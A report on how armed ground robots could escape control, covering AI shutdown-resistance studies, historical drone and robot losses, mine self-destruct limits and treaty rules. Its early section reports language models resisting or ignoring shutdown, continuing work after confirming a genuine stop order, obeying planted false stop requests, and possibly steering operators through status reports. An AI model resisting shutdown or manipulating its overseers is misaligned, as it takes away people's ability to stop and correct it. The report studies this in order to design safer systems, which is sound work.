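With 3 cases in only 10 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The button also worked through software that the model could reach, a design that the maker of an armed robot could avoid.

An earlier test gave models a series of maths problems and announced a shutdown partway through. In the version Thorstad summarises, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models, and the three most capable resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of trials. Instructing them to comply cut this to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad considers this weak evidence of a general danger, since it is one study of one harmless task and most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

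Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation, that the models had received two conflicting instructions and did not know which took priority. In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs. When warned that it must allow shutdown, it complied in 84%. When the researchers said clearly that shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000, even when they added that it would be wiped and replaced. Two OpenAI models also complied every time, in 500 runs each. The 7% figure makes the original behaviour look worse than it was, because the researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save work. The model also often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown might be part of the puzzle.

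These results are good evidence against a strong survival drive. But a commenter on the post objected that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is doing exactly what the argument predicts. That seems right, and people in a village face the same danger whether an armed robot keeps driving to save itself or to complete a delivery. The explanation matters more to the designer, because clear priorities can fix a conflict between instructions.

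*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the largest and most recent of these tests, inserted stop requests into records of programming work and gave seven models a way to check that a request came from a trusted operator. The models failed to comply in about 1.9% of 63,000 trials. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of trials on each of the three sets of tasks, while Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7% on one set. In roughly one trial in 200, the model confirmed that the request was genuine and still did not comply. In some of these trials, the model wrote that its work was nearly finished, and in others it wrote that it would stop but chose the wrong response.

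When the models could not check the source of a stop request, they more often ignored genuine requests and obeyed false ones. Qwen's rate of non-compliance rose from 11.7% to 47.5%. When the researchers planted false stop requests in the data the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none. A model that ignores false requests may also be ignoring genuine ones, so a low rate of false stops does not show that it can tell them apart.

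Good behaviour in text may not carry over to a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested how often models refuse harmful requests, not how they respond to being shut down. The models refused 73% of requests in text, but only 18 to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot with two arms. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the most obedient models in the shutdown test, refused every harmful request in text but none when it controlled a real robot.

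### What the robots at the front run

The software on Ukraine's robots mostly detects figures, helps to aim or follows a scanned road, and people do the rest. A detection program has no representation of a mission or an off switch, so the argument that software could resist being stopped doesn't apply to it.

Even software that only completes missions could be an exception if it learns by trial and error. If its designers count every simulated recall as a failure, training could favour routes where recalls don't arrive, like the valley in the table. This could happen without anyone intending it and without the software understanding what a recall is.

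A separately wired cut-off would still stop such a robot. It consists of a receiver with its own power supply and a relay that disconnects the motors and the firing circuit when a genuine stop order arrives. The driving software isn't connected to either part, so it can't prevent the shutdown. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) recommends the same principle for robots working near people, including a physical emergency brake that doesn't depend on the AI.

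This is a strong reply to the argument, but the cut-off can only stop the robot, not bring it home. It also can't act on a signal that never arrives. It could be designed to disconnect the power after a period without a signal, but then jamming could again cause false alarms.

Armies also have a reason to build software that resists being stopped, since the enemy will try to stop it. As a comparison from cyber defence, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), a NATO research group's report, describes a program, then only a design, that would run on a military vehicle's computers and fight enemy malware. It would hide from malware trying to destroy it, and its human controllers would often be unable to contact it. If such a program ran on an armed robot and mistook a genuine stop order for an attack, it might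 block the order. This is another reason why the program should be unable to control the cut-off.

### If a general-purpose model plans the mission

Researchers are already trying out general-purpose models in this role. *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* (2025) proposes making a model that interprets images and text the "central commander" of several ground robots. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave language models control of various robot bodies, including a real four-legged one. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that armies could adopt many known uses of language models through commercial cloud services with very little development work.

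A cloud service can't direct a robot that has lost contact, so an army that wanted the model to keep planning would need one small enough to run on board. Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the highest rate of non-compliance in the shutdown test, might be small enough, although one result is weak evidence about small models in general.

A model that plans missions makes the first and third premises much more plausible. It works towards a goal described in words, can consider many ways of reaching it, and has to interpret how a new order affects the old one. Even a low failure rate would matter in a large fleet. If all of Ukraine's 31,398 robot missions in October 2026 had used such a planner, and commanders had recalled one robot in a hundred, a failure rate of 1.9% would have left about six robots carrying on. That rate comes from programming tasks, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

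The designer can avoid much of this risk by routing stop and recall orders around the model, so that it can't weigh them against its mission. A stop order can go straight to the cut-off, and a recall order can go to simple driving software that already has a route home stored.

The robot's software could still influence whether anyone orders it to stop. If the model writes the robot's status reports, the commander may not learn that anything is wrong, so a separate device should send the commander the robot's position. Biyani and colleagues did not test for this kind of influence, and they note that a model would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown.

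The model's choice of route can also affect whether the robot can be stopped. A valley hides a robot from enemy drones but also blocks its radio, so a commander might approve the route for its cover and not notice that the robot could not be recalled there. The commander could require every plan to show where the robot will lose contact and for how long, using a radio map that the model did not produce.

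## When have uncrewed military vehicles escaped control?

The known cases of uncrewed military vehicles escaping control had mundane causes, such as a lost radio link, a loose wire or a command that arrived at the wrong moment. Two armed ground robots, the Russian Uran-9 and the American SWORDS, are often cited as examples, but neither is known to have driven out of its area. The vehicles that travelled a long way were aircraft. They are an imperfect comparison for ground robots because they meet few obstacles and can cover 100 km in an hour, but both depend on software that has to respond correctly when the link fails.

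### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is a Russian ground robot the size of a small tank. It carries a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and rocket launchers. An operator drives it and fires its weapons by radio, with an intended range of up to 3 km.

In April 2018 A.P. Anisimov, a senior research officer at a Russian defence ministry institute, told a conference in St Petersburg how the robot had performed in trials in Syria. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) and Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* summarise his findings. Among low-rise buildings, operators could control the robot from only 300 to 500 m away, at most a sixth of the intended distance. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

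Neither summary describes what the Uran-9 did during those losses. It probably stood still, because Anisimov's list of faults includes suspension springs and guide rollers, and he would very likely have mentioned it if the robot had driven off by itself. At 10 km/h, a vehicle could travel 15 km in an hour and a half. The summaries also don't give the total operating time, so we can't use the 19 losses to estimate how often to expect one.

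Russia adopted the Uran-9 in January 2019 despite the trials, according to Keller (2019) in *Russia’s Robot Tank Sucks, But Its Military Is Adopting It Anyway*. Anisimov had thought that robots like this would be unable to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years, and that until then they should preferably stay in one place with a repair crew nearby. The Ukrainian gun robot that held a position for 45 days worked much as he had recommended.

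The evidence for the losses of contact is fairly good, because a ministry researcher had little reason to invent failures in a Russian weapon. But it all comes from one talk, and Bendett adds "if true". SOFREP, a military news site, questioned whether the robot had been in Syria at all. No footage had appeared, and many people thought a blurry photograph said to show it in combat actually showed a modified Soviet tank. However, a Russian deputy defence minister had confirmed the tests.

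*Russia’s Killer UGV “Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks”* (Overt Defense, 2019) quotes a report by an unnamed BAE analyst. The report may not be independent confirmation, because its conclusion is worded so much like Anisimov's that the analyst may have been working from his talk. The analyst adds that the robot had only limited autonomous capabilities if it lost the signal.

### SWORDS in Iraq

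SWORDS was a bomb-disposal robot with an M249 light machine gun mounted on it. *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'* (Gilmore, 2006) describes it as about 3 feet (90 cm) tall and able to drive at up to 5 mph (8 km/h) on two tracks. A soldier controlled both the robot and the gun from a terminal. The US Army sent three to Iraq in the summer of 2007.

Kevin Fahey, the US army official in charge of ground combat programmes, said of an armed robot sent to Iraq that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". He also confirmed that the robots had never opened fire when they weren't supposed to. Two articles that used him as their source claimed much more. Popular Mechanics reported that the army pulled the robots out of Iraq after a gun moved without a command. In April 2008, The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* embellished that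 report, claiming that the robots had turned on their own side almost at once and that the army had retired them from combat.

Fahey then denied that the army had withdrawn the robots, telling the defence blog Danger Room that SWORDS was still deployed (*Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)*, 2008). A spokeswoman for the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, called the story "an urban legend". She said there had been three uncommanded movements, all before the robot's safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another, after which the company duplicated the wiring and soldering. The third happened when testers left the robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours. Its motor overheated and shut off, and the robot slid back down.

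Magnuson, in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, reported from the conference where Fahey had spoken that the robots were still in Iraq but in fixed positions behind sandbags. A Foster-Miller executive said senior army leaders were uncomfortable sending them on combat missions, for safety reasons. He complained that a robot that couldn't move might as well be a gun on a tripod. Fahey told the conference that the turret had moved without a command and that "everybody lost confidence in it". He also said the army had rushed the robot's development to meet an urgent request, without thorough engineering.

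An army official confirmed that a turret had moved without a command, but not that it had aimed at anyone or fired. It is unclear when and where this happened. If the manufacturer's list is complete, none of the movements took place in Iraq, but the manufacturer had a financial interest in playing down incidents. Shay (2010), an army officer at the US Naval War College, says in *Pandora's Box* that the army never publicly stated exactly what happened. She quotes a project official who mentioned unspecified "technical issues" and said that soldiers had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not yet used the machine gun in combat.

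SWORDS is therefore a case of losing control of a weapon rather than of a vehicle straying. The only uncommanded travel anyone has described was the slide down a test slope.

### Ground robots lost in Ukraine

Ukraine has far more ground robots than either of those programmes had, so it must also have lost far more. Verkkouutiset's *Robotit eivät vuoda verta* (2026), a Finnish article, reports that about 15,000 robots had gone to 167 units since the start of 2025. If, as an illustration, only 1% of the 31,398 missions in October 2026 had ended with a robot stuck and out of contact, that would be about 300 robots in one month. Most of these robots would have been carrying supplies, not weapons.

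Reports of individual cases rarely include enough detail to establish what failed. In a typical case from November 2026, two cyclists helped free a combat robot from the mud. According to Mukhina, the robot went back to work afterwards, and nothing suggests that it had left its intended area or that its radio had failed.

Confirmed cases of an army capturing and reusing an enemy's ground robot are hard to find. Insurgents in Iraq reportedly turned a bomb-disposal robot into a mobile bomb, but the robot was originally unarmed and the account is second-hand.

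At least one of the armies fighting in Ukraine has probably got a captured robot's software working. It would have a good reason to keep this secret, since the robot's owners would change the codes on their other robots if they found out.

### The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is an uncrewed US Navy helicopter that weighs up to 3,150 pounds (1,430 kg). Some versions can carry rockets or missiles. Operators control it from a ground station, and if the link fails, its software is supposed to fly it back to base.

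On 2 August 2010, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with a Fire Scout about 75 minutes into a test flight. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the aircraft veered north-west, away from the base, and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that a command apparently reached the aircraft just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and it abandoned the routine. The article also quotes a rear admiral who blamed a "software logic flaw".

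The Navy did not publish the faulty code, but such a fault could arise if the software checks for a lost link only once. The software detects the loss and prepares to return the vehicle home. One last message gets through, so the software records the link as restored and cancels the return. When the link then fails for good, the software does not check again. A ground robot programmed to halt when it loses contact could drive on for the same reason. A timer that restarts after every valid message would avoid this.

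The helicopter flew about 23 miles (37 km) off course. (FlightGlobal gives the distance as both 32 km and 20 nautical miles, but 20 nautical miles is 37 km.) A Navy spokesman told CBS News that it was out of contact for about 20 minutes and was about 40 miles from Washington. A Droid TW-12.7 at top speed would cover only about 2.3 km in that time.

The operators switched to a second ground control station, regained control and landed the helicopter at a nearby airfield. This is the only case here in which people regained control of a vehicle after its lost-link software had failed. They could do so only because the helicopter accepted commands from the spare station. If strict security checks had locked that station out, the helicopter would have flown on.

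The evidence for the Fire Scout fault is better than for any of the ground robot cases. The Navy admitted the fault, named officers described it, and their accounts agree on the main points. The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts, developed a software correction, and was then ready to resume flights in September, this time in Arizona, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010). By the time the fault was reported, the fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. Faults like this one, which appear only when a message arrives at exactly the wrong moment, can go undetected through a lot of testing.

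### The Shadow that flew from Arizona to Colorado

The RQ-7 Shadow is an uncrewed US Army reconnaissance aircraft with a 20-foot (6 m) wingspan. Soldiers control it from a ground station. If it loses contact, its software should bring it home or make it circle until the link returns.

On 31 January 2017 soldiers launched a Shadow drone on a training flight from Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona and lost contact with it almost immediately. It turned sharply right, flew into New Mexico and then headed north, according to DSIAC's *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL, Ends up Crashing into Tree* (2017), a summary on a Defense Department site. Nine days later a hiker found it, missing a wing, in a tree in the mountains west of Denver, 623 miles (about 1,000 km) from Fort Huachuca.

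That was eight times the aircraft's normal range, which *A Military Drone Took A 600-Mile Joyride Across the U.S* (Vanian, 2017) gives as 77 miles. But the 77 miles is probably the distance at which soldiers can operate it, not the distance it can fly on a full tank. Stars and Stripes, the US military newspaper, noted that a Shadow circling over an objective can fly further than that. Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official cited earlier on operational risk, told the newspaper that the fuel on board could have been enough. The aircraft can stay up for eight or nine hours, so it would have needed to average 111 to 125 km/h, and a strong south-west wind may have helped.

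Ground robots can also travel beyond their operators' control range. The Droid's operator can be up to 5 km away, but the robot can travel 25 km on one charge. A unit that searched only within 5 km of the control station would cover 4% of the area the robot could reach in theory.

The army searched for the Shadow in the wrong place. After finding nothing near Fort Huachuca, it concluded that the drone had probably crashed and disintegrated in the area, according to CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado*. But The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017) reports that a Civil Air Patrol officer said his radar team had tracked it for the first 500 miles, until it disappeared in the mountains on Colorado's southern border. The team may have reconstructed the track from radar recordings only later, or the information may never have reached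 the people searching.

The distance the Shadow flew is certain because the hiker found the wreck. But the army had not explained the cause of the flight when these articles appeared, and the press was speculating when it suggested that the return-home software had failed.

### Reapers and border crossings

The MQ-9 Reaper is a larger aircraft that can carry missiles and bombs. The Register's article on the Fire Scout briefly mentions one that stopped responding to its operators over Afghanistan and didn't follow its lost-link procedure. When the operators couldn't regain control, an American fighter shot it down to stop it from crossing into a neighbouring country. The article gives no date or distance, so this is weak evidence about the cause, but it does show that a military may destroy its own aircraft when it can't recall it.

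Another US Air Force Reaper crashed on 6 May 2017 after its ground station lost the aircraft's signal as it was coming in to land from a combat support mission. The crew failed to restore the link, and the aircraft ran out of fuel. Nobody recovered any wreckage. According to Air Combat Command, investigators blamed interference from a second Reaper on the ground, which was transmitting at high power. This finding is fairly strong because it comes from an official investigation. Many ground robots operating close together could interfere with one another's signals in the same way.

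Defence Blog reports that a French fighter jet shot down an unidentified drone that had entered Latvian airspace. Without knowing whose drone it was, nobody could be sure whether it had strayed or someone had sent it there on purpose. Soldiers facing an unknown armed robot at a border would have the same problem and might well fire on it.

### Has a ground robot with autonomous targeting ever strayed?

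None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a ground robot with autonomous targeting leaving its intended area. Soldiers controlled the guns on SWORDS, and operators fire the guns on most Ukrainian robots. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small aerial drones, but according to Ryan, the ground robots still needed human operators.

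The Uran-9 comes closest to being an autonomous armed robot that escaped control. According to the BAE report quoted by Overt Defense, it has a "limited ability" to detect, identify and engage enemies without manual intervention. Operators lost control of it for up to an hour and a half, but no account says that it moved or fired during that time, or that anyone had switched on an autonomous mode. Bendett wrote in 2018 that its developers had not yet achieved fully autonomous operation.

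The lack of a confirmed case is very weak evidence that such robots stay where they should. Suppose that robots with autonomous targeting have carried out $n$ missions, that each mission has a chance $p$ of ending in straying, and that a share $q$ of those incidents becomes public. The chance that the public has heard of none is

$$(1-pq)^n$$

Setting this to 5% gives, approximately,

$$p \approx \frac{3}{nq}$$

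The table shows the highest rate of straying that is consistent with the public having heard of no cases. If the true rate were higher, there would be at least a 95% chance that the public had heard of one.

| Missions so far | If every incident becomes public | If one in ten becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

If there had been 100 missions and one incident in ten became public, nearly a third of the missions could have gone astray without anyone outside the army hearing about it. Even at the 0.3% rate in the bottom row, about 94 robots would stray in a month with as many missions as October 2026. Nobody publishes the number of missions by robots with autonomous targeting, but it is probably small.

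The calculation also treats missions as independent. A fleet that shares faulty software could have a perfect record until many of its robots fail at once, so even the bottom row may understate the risk.

The share of incidents that becomes public is probably low as well. Fahey warned, in Magnuson's account, that one serious accident could keep the army from fielding an armed robot for 10 to 20 years, which is a good reason to prevent accidents but also to keep quiet about them. An army that admits losing contact with its robots may also reveal that the enemy's jamming works. Ukrainian units earn points for successful missions, so they have little to gain from describing the ones that went wrong. And a unit whose robot disappears behind enemy lines may never learn whether it strayed or was destroyed by a drone.

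The aircraft incidents were harder to hide than similar incidents with ground robots would be. Navy controllers were in touch with civil aviation authorities while the Fire Scout was off course, and a hiker found the Shadow, but few outsiders will come across a ground robot close to the front.

Militaries do disclose some failures. Anisimov described the Uran-9's failures at a conference, and the US Air Force published the cause of the 2017 Reaper crash. If militaries investigated ground-robot losses in the same way and published the results, a long period without a reported case would be much better evidence of safety.

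## What do mines show about time limits built into weapons?

Nobody has published a record of how ground robots with autonomous targeting behave over thousands of missions, but armies have long experience with mines, which pose a similar problem. An armed mine attacks whatever sets it off, with no further human decision, and it stays behind when the soldiers who laid it leave. The National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) explains that armies use mines because they can delay or kill the enemy autonomously, at a safe distance from friendly troops.

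Most mines, like robots that are out of control, could not be recalled, so governments and engineers tried to make them harmless after a set time. The results are the best evidence of how well such a limit works in war, though mines differ from armed robots in that almost no mines can move and none of those described here can aim a gun.

### One hour for a drifting mine

The oldest of these limits applies to sea mines that explode when a ship touches them. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the text published by the US State Department, forbids laying unanchored mines of this kind unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. In an hour, a mine drifting at 2 knots would travel 3.7 km, while the Droid machine-gun robot could drive 7 km.

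Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings. This rule limits where a mine can be armed, and it works without estimating the mine's position because a broken mooring shows that the mine has left its area. A designer could meet the rule with a switch that stays in the armed position only while the mooring cable is taut. Similarly, a robot guarding a fixed post could have a gun that draws its power through a cable from the post. False satellite signals could not defeat this limit, but the robot could not fight beyond the cable's reach.

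The convention has had less legal force than its wording suggests. It applies only if every country fighting in a war has joined it, and *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history, concludes that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. The treaty also effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which can detect a ship without touching it. The article nevertheless finds that the convention influenced customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

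### Thirty days and 120 days

The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), which belongs to the CCW, sets numerical limits for land mines. They apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft deliver from a distance. The protocol requires two mechanisms:

- Self-destruction destroys the mine automatically. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
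- Self-deactivation, a term that the current draft rules on autonomous weapons also use, is a backup. In the protocol it means that an essential part, such as a battery, runs out irreversibly. With both mechanisms combined, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them activate, the limits allow

$$10{,}000 \times 0.10 = 1{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10$$

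Of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. If 10% fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable at least 99% of those.

The protocol sets no limit for the days in between, so people living nearby could face hundreds of working mines for almost three months. It also sets no numerical limits for anti-tank mines. Those delivered from a distance must have a self-destruct or similar mechanism and a backup, but only "to the extent feasible".

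Hand-laid anti-personnel mines do not need timers if soldiers fence, mark and monitor the area, and clear it before they abandon it. An army that loses the area to an enemy attack is exempt from these requirements for as long as it cannot meet them. That exception is hard to avoid, but the protection can then disappear when the front moves, which is also when a robot's boundary becomes outdated. States could also wait up to nine years before applying the 30-day and 120-day requirements to existing mines.

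The Hague treaty's one-hour limit starts when the mine's user loses control of it, while the protocol's 30-day limit starts when the mine is in place. A robot timer that starts when the radio link is lost works like the Hague limit, so an enemy can start it by jamming the link or keep resetting it with a copied signal. A timer that starts at deployment avoids both problems, provided that no radio message can change it. But a robot that goes wrong on the first day can then keep operating until the timer runs out.

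### How a mine's timer works

The most detailed comparison of promised and observed reliability comes from the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Its report *Military Operations* (2002) covers American mines in the 1991 Gulf War.

American forces reported using 117,634 mines in that war, all with self-destruct timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. GAO quotes an army field manual on how such a mine works. It must receive two arming signals at launch, one usually physical, such as spin or acceleration, and one electronic, which also starts the timer. After a delay that lets it come to rest, the mine tests its circuits. About 0.5% fail that test and destroy themselves at once. The others stay active until something sets them off or until 80 to 100% of the set time has passed, so a four-hour mine may explode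 after 3 hours and 12 minutes. If the timer fails, the battery is supposed to run out within 120 days.

According to GAO, the Defense Department claimed that self-destruction worked 99.99% of the time and that the battery backup worked more than 99.999% of the time. Those figures came from proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years. No mine was left live. The tests are strong evidence for the conditions they covered. If mines stayed live at a rate above about one in 22,000, testing that many would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one.

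The field manual stated that no mine should remain after the set time, but also that 2 to 5% fail to self-destruct as intended, a much higher rate than the department's. For the Gulf War, the manual's rate implies between 2,350 and 5,880 failures, compared with about 12 at the department's rate. Even the manual's rate would satisfy the protocol's 10% limit.

### What a clearance team found in Kuwait

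After the war, an American company called Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS) cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield. It reported finding 1,977 duds, meaning American mines that had failed to work as designed. The table compares its count of each type with the number American forces said they had used in the whole war.

| Type of mine | Used in the war | Duds in one sector | Duds as a share of those used |
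|---|---|---|---|
| Gator, anti-tank | 89,235 | 205 | 0.2% |
| Gator, anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
| ADAM, anti-personnel | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| RAAM, anti-tank | 432 | 746 | 173% |
| All | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% |

Aircraft dropped the Gator mines, and artillery fired the other two types. The RAAM row can't be right, because it lists more duds (746) than mines fired (432). The Department of Defense cited this discrepancy to argue that the company's data were unreliable and that it had misidentified some of the ordnance. Alternatively, American forces may have fired more mines than they recorded. The army was unsure whether it had laid two further minefields. GAO did not resolve the discrepancy, but noted that the department had offered no alternative data and had used the company's figures in its own study. A department official who visited the clearance work had also thought the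 records thorough and accurate.

Dropping both artillery types from the count leaves 1,046 Gator duds in a single sector. That is about 90 times the 12 failures expected for the entire war, so errors in the RAAM figures can't explain most of the gap.

A better defence of the timers is that many of these mines may never have armed. In Gator tests, 99% of the mines survived hitting the ground, but 3% of the surviving anti-tank mines and 5% of the surviving anti-personnel mines did not arm. At those rates, about 4,000 of the Gators used in the war would have landed intact but not armed. The protocol's limits cover only activated mines, so these would not count as failures. The department's 99.99% figure and the company's count of 1,977 duds might then both be roughly right.

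Mines that fail to self-destruct on time may still be dangerous. One anti-tank mine in the tests didn't explode when triggered, but activated when someone picked it up and shook it. Former CMS employees said that the mines they found had not self-destructed as designed and could have been hazardous. Some believed they had seen Gators explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, possibly because of the heat. If they were right, a mine can still kill long after its battery should have died. Military disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching a Gator, which is the longest timer setting plus a safety margin of about half that time.

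Other tests suggest that timers caused some failures but not all. In a test of 564 mines from another system, Volcano, 66 failed, including 24 that had not armed, one hazardous dud and one that exploded late. An army study put the dud rate for RAAM at over 7% with short timers and over 10% with long ones. The army also suspended a whole batch of ADAM mines that failed a test, so failures can come in groups.

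The ground probably made the problem worse. According to the service manuals, these mines become less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides and vegetation, and 5 to 15% come to rest on their edges. Landing position doesn't affect a robot's timer, but mud, cold and damaged wiring could, in ways that a test on a dry range would miss.

### Mines in the wrong place

A timer also does little to protect soldiers who don't know where a weapon is or when its time runs out. One army report said the air force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without recording or reporting them. Ground units then found themselves in Gator minefields they hadn't been told about. A Defense Department fact sheet said the locations and timer settings were "next to impossible to obtain" and to pass to ground commanders. Even an accurate record of the planned area would have been incomplete, since many scattered mines land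 outside it.

Service records list no American casualties from American mines, but they list 46 from mines of unidentified origin, some of which could have been American. Timothy Connolly, a former defence official, told Human Rights Watch that many officers had privately said they would never use scattered mines in their own area of operations, because they did not want their soldiers' lives to depend on the timers. His account is second-hand, but it agrees with the military's reports that some commanders were reluctant to use mines where their troops might have to pass.

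Mines can also move after they land. Marines in the Gulf War found that blowing sand covered surface mines and exposed buried ones. Water can carry a mine much further, which is why the Hague convention treats drifting mines more strictly than anchored ones. If a flood moves a land mine, a clearance team using the original record may search the wrong field, but the mine's timer will still work unless the water has damaged it. This is an advantage of time limits over limits on place, and it would also apply to a robot whose position estimate is wrong.

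### The minefield that moved itself

In June 2000, DARPA began its Self-Healing Minefield programme, which funded mines designed to move. Once an attacker clears one lane through an ordinary minefield, a whole column of tanks can use it. In the new design, the remaining mines would move to close the gap.

*Self-healing minefield* (2004), a paper on the programme, describes anti-tank mines linked by radio in a network that mapped their relative positions without GPS. When the mines detected a breach, software in each one calculated a response, and some fired small rockets to hop into the cleared path. Each mine had eight rockets that it could fire independently. The programme ended with a demonstration of 100 mines at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, in April 2003.

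The military case for the idea came partly from simulation. *Preliminary report on self-healing minefield (frogs) concepts and utility in battle* (2000), a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study, simulated a defence against a North Korean mechanised battalion. The defenders lost with no mines, with anti-tank mines, and with a mixture of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. They won only with the hopping mines, and still took heavy casualties. The attackers' best response was to clear a much wider lane. The Register quotes DARPA as saying that the enemy would have to attack repeatedly or breach a wide area, using up the mines around the lane.

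These mines were an early example of a weapon that moved itself within an area. They selected where to go, moved there and attacked vehicles without a further human decision. Tom Altschuler, who had overseen the programme, said in *Mobile Minefield* (2003) that the field "acts more like a fluid" than a static obstacle. According to the article, the mines could hop hundreds of metres if necessary.

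That distance is plausible for an earlier design powered by a piston. Sandia Lab News' *Hop to it* (2000) describes an experimental mine platform that jumped 10 to 20 feet (3 to 6 m) high and carried fuel for about 100 hops. A smaller model from the same laboratory jumped twice as far as it jumped high. If the mine platform did the same, a full tank would take it 600 to 1,200 m. A software fault could not extend that range, because the platform would need refuelling to go further. Rocket-powered mines had an even simpler limit of eight hops each.

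The network's map shows the mines' positions relative to each other, so it can show whether they are correctly spaced but not whether the whole field is where it should be. If every mine shifted 200 m to the east, the distances between them would stay the same. The mines would need at least one fixed reference point to detect the change. The same problem applies to groups of robots.

Hopping also makes clearance harder. The mines' sensors might not distinguish a deminer opening a safe lane after the war from an enemy breaching the field. So a reliable timer, or an off command that still worked, would matter more for these mines than for ordinary ones.

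### How far the comparison holds

While its radio works, a robot's unit can track it and order it to stop, which soldiers could not do with the mines in Kuwait. The US military has wanted similar features in its mines. Its reports after the Gulf War recommended mines that soldiers could turn on and off. According to James Madison University's *Army researchers building ‘smart’ land mines for future combat* (2019), army leaders envisaged minefields that a commander could watch by satellite and that soldiers could retrieve and reuse. The War Zone's *The Army Wants Networked Mines That Leap Up* describes a 2021 request for anti-tank mines that would attack from above and later be networked to reduce the risk to bystanders. Mines and robots may therefore become more alike.

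Tracking alone would not have prevented the problem with the unrecorded Gator missions, because the people who knew about the mines did not tell those who needed to know. Likewise, a robot's position data doesn't help a neighbouring unit that can't see the data.

Engineers can also test a robot's timer more easily than a mine's, because a self-destruct test destroys the mine, while a robot that disarms electronically can repeat the test the next day. If a design has no failures in 3,000 independent trials, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%. A hundred robots could reach that number with 30 trials each, although repeated trials of one robot are not fully independent. The trials would have to include mud, cold and jamming, or the results could be misleading in the same way as those from the proving-ground tests.

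A driving robot's battery usually lasts hours, compared with up to 120 days for a mine's, but this is a limited safeguard because someone can recharge the robot. The protocol's definition of self-deactivation requires the exhaustion to be irreversible, so a flat rechargeable battery would not qualify. A designer could come closer to meeting that definition by giving the firing circuit a separate single-use battery that runs down after a set time. Even if replacing that battery required a workshop, captors who had one could still do it.

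The biggest difference between mines and armed robots is how much harm one failure can do. Some unexploded munitions can injure people 100 m away. The Droid's gun is accurate to 1 km, so even a stationary robot could threaten an area about 100 times as large, and it carries 300 rounds. It can also drive towards people, while a mine usually injures only those who come to it. At a 10% failure rate, one robot in ten would still be armed after its time limit, and some of those might still be moving. A standard for robots would therefore have to be much stricter than the one for mines.

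## What limits do governments require?

Treaties on mines set time limits and permitted failure rates, but governments haven't agreed how far an armed ground robot may travel, how long it may stay armed or how reliably it must switch itself off. An army that uses one must follow the general law of war, which covers every weapon, and any rules its own government has set. States in the CCW talks have been drafting rules for weapons with autonomous targeting. Their draft of December 2025 included limits on area and time, but the group had weakened or removed some of these by the time it adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

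### What existing law already requires

International humanitarian law requires the people who plan an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. These duties apply whether an armed robot is driven remotely or picks its own targets.

The December draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems restates the rule that nobody may use an autonomous weapon if its "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes this body of law, treats the rule as an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

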